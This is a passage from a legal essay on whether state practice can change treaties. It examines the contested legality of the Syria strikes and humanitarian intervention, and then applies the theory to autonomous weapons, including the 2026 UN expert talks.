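The evidence is mostly other governments' statements in the following days. Scharf counted 38 states that approved of the strikes in terms that implied legality, such as "justified" or "appropriate". Many of these states did so through a joint NATO statement. Eleven said intervention without the Council's authorization was unlawful. In the Council, only Russia, China and Bolivia voted for a Russian draft condemning the strikes. Eight members voted against it and four abstained.

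De Beer and Tladi read the same record and find no new rule. Tladi was then the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on peremptory norms. They write that none of the public endorsements made by states other than the three attackers before the Council met mentioned humanitarian intervention. Ireland and Belgium expressed "understanding". The Netherlands called the response "understandable", which is not the same as lawful. Sweden voted against the Russian draft but insisted that states must act consistently with the Charter, and Austria said that strikes without a UN mandate are in principle prohibited. De Beer and Tladi also interpret words like "proportionate response", which Spain and Estonia used, differently. They see them as the language of armed reprisal, the use of force to punish a state for something it has already done, which international law forbids.

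De Beer and Tladi make the stronger argument, because the states' statements are too ambiguous to establish a new rule. A government may vote against a Russian resolution because it dislikes Russia's motives, and it may welcome a strike that it thinks unlawful. De Beer and Tladi sometimes read too much into the record themselves. For example, Poland's remark that competent international bodies should take such decisions is weak evidence that Poland thought the strikes illegal. Monica Hakimi, whose view they discuss, suggested that states had condoned one operation without endorsing any general exception, which fits the reactions well. Her suggestion also reveals a problem with Crootof's starting point that conduct nobody criticizes as unlawful is "apparently acceptable," since states can find a particular act acceptable and still want to keep the rule against it.

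More than a hundred states said nothing publicly. Scharf treats silence on a matter of general concern as acquiescence. Johnston disagrees, because in 2000 the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, had already rejected a right of humanitarian intervention, and its members did not need to repeat this whenever a government claimed otherwise. Johnston also treats custom as the sum of all relevant practice and *opinio juris*, so one contrary incident may have virtually no effect on the rule (*Rules of change and the nature of customary international law*, 2024).

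### The ban as a peremptory norm

Most international lawyers regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, although James Green has questioned this. If the ban is peremptory, ordinary custom cannot create an exception to it, and anyone who relies on custom must show that the peremptory norm itself has changed.

According to Johnston's 2022 thesis, a "very large majority" of states would have to accept the exception, which is more than the widespread and representative support that ordinary custom needs. They would also have to accept it expressly, because a state that merely acts against a peremptory norm is presumed to be breaking the law, and other states' silence is usually weak evidence that they agree. Changes to the other rules are void unless the peremptory norm changes first or at the same time.

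States once came closer to this threshold than they did over Syria, but still fell short. In the 1960s and 1970s, many socialist and non-aligned states claimed a right to give military support to peoples fighting colonial rule. A 1965 General Assembly resolution called such struggles legitimate and invited states to provide "material and moral assistance". Seventy-four members voted for it, six voted against, 27 abstained and ten did not vote, so fewer than two thirds supported even this careful wording. Johnston concludes that despite years of practice, no new exception emerged because colonial powers such as Britain and France kept opposing it.

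In Johnston's view, the Charter would still forbid humanitarian intervention even if a very large majority of states accepted it. The new custom would allow states to intervene but not require them to, so a state could comply with both the custom and the stricter treaty by not intervening. Because the two rules do not conflict, the treaty stands until every member agrees to a new reading or the members amend it.

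Johnston's point about permissive custom is a stronger argument against Crootof than the peremptory status of the ban. Peremptory status raises the number of states that must accept a change, which her theory can accommodate, and if anything it supports her claim that arguing from custom takes consensus. Johnston's point would defeat the theory for any treaty that prohibits something, including the London Protocol on submarines. To answer it, a defender of Crootof must argue that later custom changes what the treaty itself requires, even where a state could obey both rules.

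Johnston would generally also require states to expressly accept a reinterpretation that creates an exception, so the ban's peremptory status does not make reinterpretation easier. A government can avoid this requirement only by claiming that the ban never covered humanitarian strikes and so does not need to change. This gives governments another reason to prefer the argument that Crootof thinks encourages unilateral action.

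In practice, states have been less strict than the theory. The African Union's founding treaty appears to let the organization intervene by force in a member state in grave circumstances, which on its face conflicts with the peremptory ban. Johnston observes that nobody has seriously suggested the treaty is void, more than twenty years after states concluded it. She says this is partly because the provision can be read in a way that avoids the conflict, and adds that this could change if the Union began to use the provision.

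## Autonomous weapons and law made by state practice

The UN Charter's ban on force is a clear written rule that almost every state has accepted, and any more permissive custom has to overcome it. Autonomous weapons are nearly the opposite case, because no treaty deals with them specifically and armed forces already use them. Crootof's own writing on these weapons is mostly about how states should regulate them, so applying her 2016 theory of treaty change to them extends that theory.

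### Weapons already in use

In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Crootof defines an autonomous weapon system as one that draws on gathered information and preprogrammed constraints and "is capable of independently selecting and engaging targets." The test is whether a person must act before the weapon uses lethal force against a specific target. A drone is not autonomous if its operator has to confirm each strike, even if it flies itself. Some Chinese and Russian sea mines are autonomous because they determine when to release a torpedo and which target to attack.

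When Crootof wrote, supporters and opponents of a ban mostly agreed that autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Human Rights Watch had said so in 2012, and the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher wrote in 2013 that none had "even left the drawing board." Crootof replied that several armed forces already had them. Besides the mines, she listed systems that reportedly patrolled Israeli, Russian and South Korean borders and bases, and Israeli and British missiles that find their own targets after launch.

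Crootof concluded that autonomous weapons could not be unlawful as a class, because states were using them with "little to no critique." She also concluded that a complete ban would probably fail, because states would be reluctant to give up weapons that were both lawful and uniquely effective. Of eight qualities that seem to help a ban succeed, she found that only civil society engagement clearly favored a ban on these weapons. She wanted states to regulate them deliberately and soon, because law can "channel the development and use" of a technology if states act before it becomes established.

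The first conclusion resembles the starting point of her 2016 article, that conduct nobody calls unlawful is apparently acceptable. It has the same weakness, made worse by her own evidence. If nearly everyone believed that autonomous weapons did not exist, other governments' silence can hardly show that they accepted such weapons. At most, they accepted particular mines and missiles that they did not think of as autonomous. That is enough for her purpose in 2015, since a single lawful example disproves the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but it would not show that custom permits a newer weapon, such as a drone that searches a city for people to attack.

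### The limits of analogy

Crootof returned to the subject in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018). Lawyers usually apply existing law to a new technology by treating it as a version of something familiar. The two obvious analogies for an autonomous weapon are an ordinary weapon and a soldier, and they lead to different rules. A weapon is lawful if anyone can use it lawfully, while a soldier must be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In 2018 an autonomous system could meet the first standard, because a commander could send it somewhere with no civilians, but Crootof thought it could not meet the second. Deploying it was therefore lawful if it was treated as a weapon and unlawful if it was treated as a soldier.

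Both sides in the debate switch between the two models when it suits them, and Crootof admits having done so herself. She also considers child soldiers and animals, which can act unpredictably and cannot be guilty of war crimes. But states ban the use of child soldiers to protect children, and there is almost no law on animals in combat. She concludes that existing rules cannot simply be transferred to these weapons and that states need to add new rules. Many current systems cause little controversy because they are similar enough to older weapons. It is much less clear how the law applies to a system that keeps learning in the field, or to one that consists only of software.

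The choice of analogy also matters for custom, because it determines which earlier practice counts. If a drone that hunts tanks is a more advanced sea mine, its defenders can cite decades in which states used and tolerated mines, but if it is more like a soldier, they have very little practice to cite.

### No treaty yet

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, and adopted its report by consensus. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's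 chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the report includes a working definition, a requirement of human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability.

The definition comes close to Crootof's. An earlier draft in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person had set the target's parameters in advance. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the talks, the chair explained that the final version depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that an attacker has chosen and a general class of targets within which the machine chooses. The definition covers systems that choose within a class.

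Delegates disagreed about what they had achieved. Austria regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. It wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin at once. Russia said that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but thought each state should decide how to exercise it.

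The review conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years, but it did not settle whether those rules would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a Geneva philanthropic group that also counts India among the main opponents of negotiations. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any of these states can block a protocol.

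Support for a treaty has nevertheless grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, more than 70 had said so (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on the subject every year since 2023. In 2025, 156 states backed the draft resolution, and in October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

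These majorities are weak evidence of a customary rule against autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) restates the existing rule that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It asks the convention's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations," but it does not require a human to approve each attack. It also recognizes that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. A state that asks for negotiations on a new rule may well think that the law does not yet contain it.

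Türkiye tried to prevent the experts' text from being used as evidence of custom. Before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said that joining the consensus was not an acknowledgment that the text reflected "settled rules of customary international law." He added that "must" in the text meant only what each state was already obliged to do. Statements like this make *opinio juris* harder to infer from a consensus document, because they show that a government can accept the wording and reject its legal significance. They also show that some governments take the possibility of law forming through such documents seriously enough to guard against it.

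### What custom could change now

Without a treaty specific to autonomous weapons, later custom can only affect general treaties. The most important is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which adds to the Geneva Conventions' rules on wars between states. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take precautions in attack. It does not require a person to approve each strike, so an attack without such approval does not in itself contradict the text.

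Practice is therefore more likely to produce a new reading of the Protocol than to modify it. The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack." Suppose an officer tells a drone in the morning to destroy any tank it finds within a certain area, and the drone finds one in the afternoon. If states accept that the officer decided upon that attack, the words stay the same but their meaning broadens slightly. Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, took a similar position in September on the experts' draft. Its delegate said that the draft's references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

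Custom would modify the Protocol only if it conflicted with the text. Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. If armed forces began to let machines attack anyone who was slightly more likely than not to be a fighter, and states generally accepted this as lawful, the practice would be hard to call an interpretation of that rule. On Crootof's theory, custom would have changed the treaty, and civilians in states that had never agreed to the change would have lost protection. There is no sign that governments accept such a standard, and the emphasis on existing law in the General Assembly and at the expert talks suggests that they do not.

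### A treaty that requires human approval

Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention if its consensus rule keeps blocking them. The major military powers might well stay out of a treaty made that way. Suppose 60 states join such a treaty, and it requires a human to approve each attack before a weapon carries it out.

A few years later, several parties equip their ships with guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for approval, because a missile can arrive within seconds. They say so publicly and nobody objects. This looks like adaptive interpretation, because the parties were probably not thinking of missiles when they wrote "attack", and the officer who switched the gun on approved its use in a general way.

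Then some parties send out drones that spend a day looking for military trucks and destroy any they find. If the treaty doesn't define "attack", these governments can argue that the whole mission is one attack and that a commander approved it. But if the treaty says that every strike on a separate target is an attack, they can't argue this, and they are either breaking the treaty or changing it.

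Wide use of the drones would not be enough to change the rule that a person must approve each strike. As with the submarine rule, how states legally justify the use also matters. A government confirms the old rule if it says that its operator did approve the strike, or that an emergency excused the lack of approval. To help change the rule, it would have to claim that states may lawfully destroy military trucks without approval for each strike. Other states would then have to generally accept that claim, including some whose trucks the drones were destroying. The new custom would cover only what states had accepted. If they had accepted only strikes on vehicles, a drone would still need a person's approval before attacking a soldier on foot.

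A persistent objector would presumably keep its rights under the old text. In a war against two allied parties, one of which had objected, the same drone might need approval to strike one army's trucks but not the other's. Commanders would find this difference hard to apply, and it would put pressure on the objector to accept the change.

Johnston objects that permissive custom leaves a stricter treaty in force. This objection is particularly strong here because the treaty's whole purpose is to forbid something that states might otherwise do. Statements by the treaty's parties that the duty itself had relaxed would be a much better answer to the objection than the conduct of states that never joined.

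The most uncomfortable part of the theory is the role of states outside the treaty. With 60 parties, more than 130 states remain free to use the drones without breaking any promise, and their conduct counts toward general custom. If custom can modify the treaty, states that refused to join could help loosen it for those that did. Silence from the parties would put the rule at risk, but they could defend it by protesting every use and by formally reaffirming the rule at regular intervals, as states did with the submarine rule in the 1930s.

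The rule could also spread in the other direction, to states that never joined. Those states would have to require human approval in practice and say that the law obliges them to. The conduct of the 60 parties is weaker evidence, because they may only be complying with their treaty. The American jurist Richard Baxter pointed out around 1970 that the more states join a treaty, the harder it becomes to show what the law is outside the treaty. National policies are also ambiguous evidence. The US Defense Department has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, but it can rewrite its own policy, so following the directive is poor evidence that the United States believes the law requires it to do so.

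### Practice that outsiders cannot see

Custom depends on conduct that other states can see and judge. When a submarine sank a ship without warning, survivors could describe what had happened. But someone who finds a truck destroyed by a drone usually cannot tell whether a person chose the target. As Crootof notes in *Limits of Analogy*, an operator may be able to switch the same system between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Even a drone that keeps attacking after its radio link fails may be flying toward a target that someone selected earlier.

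Reports from current wars have the same limitation. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing use of autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Such reports leave little doubt that armed forces are using weapons with autonomous functions. But they rarely establish which strikes happened without human approval, and in 2018 Crootof classed most unmanned drones as semi-autonomous. To prove a custom of attacks without human approval, a lawyer would need records that the armed forces have good reason to keep secret.

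The experts' definition is based on capability, so inspectors could in principle identify an autonomous weapon by examining it, without knowing how anyone had used it. But a system with that capability is still classed as autonomous when a person approves every shot. Counting every deployment as autonomous practice would therefore exaggerate how often machines had chosen targets.

Other states' silence about a practice is hard to interpret. Even those that suspect it may say nothing because they lack proof or want the same weapons. Unless a government explains openly what its weapons do and why that is lawful, their lack of protest shows very little. Secrecy therefore hinders a state that wants to change the law, although it helps one that only wants to avoid criticism.

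### Is new law needed?

Schmitt and Thurnher thought a ban premature. In a separate reply to critics, Schmitt argued that commanders can use autonomous weapons in compliance with the existing rules, and that the weapons might spare more civilians than human soldiers would. Russia now takes much the same position. On this view, the general rules are adequate and states should apply them to each weapon as it appears. But general rules specify little about how much control is enough. If states rely on existing law, the first to field the weapons will decide much of this through their practice, and the law will change as a result.

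Supporters of a ban argued that machines could never distinguish civilians reliably or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that nobody would be answerable for their crimes. The technical part of this argument becomes riskier to rely on as the technology improves. The objection to delegating the decision to kill does not depend on accuracy. Many current proposals are narrower than a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit systems "designed or used to target humans directly" and restrict the others to targets that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). Such a rule answers Crootof's 2015 objection better than a total ban does, because states could keep weapons that shoot down missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the November conference that a failure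 to act decisively would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss offer a different account of how change happens. In a 2018 article in the *Review of International Studies*, they argued that developing and using autonomous weapons can change ideas of what is appropriate without formal law-making. On their account, engineers and soldiers can make a small human role seem normal before any government has taken a legal position on it. The test for custom misses this kind of change because it requires *opinio juris*, meaning that states accept the practice as law. Their account also fits weapons that governments rarely discuss in public. But a court could not decide whether a treaty still requires a person to approve an attack from a change in what soldiers find normal. It would still have to look for *opinio juris*.
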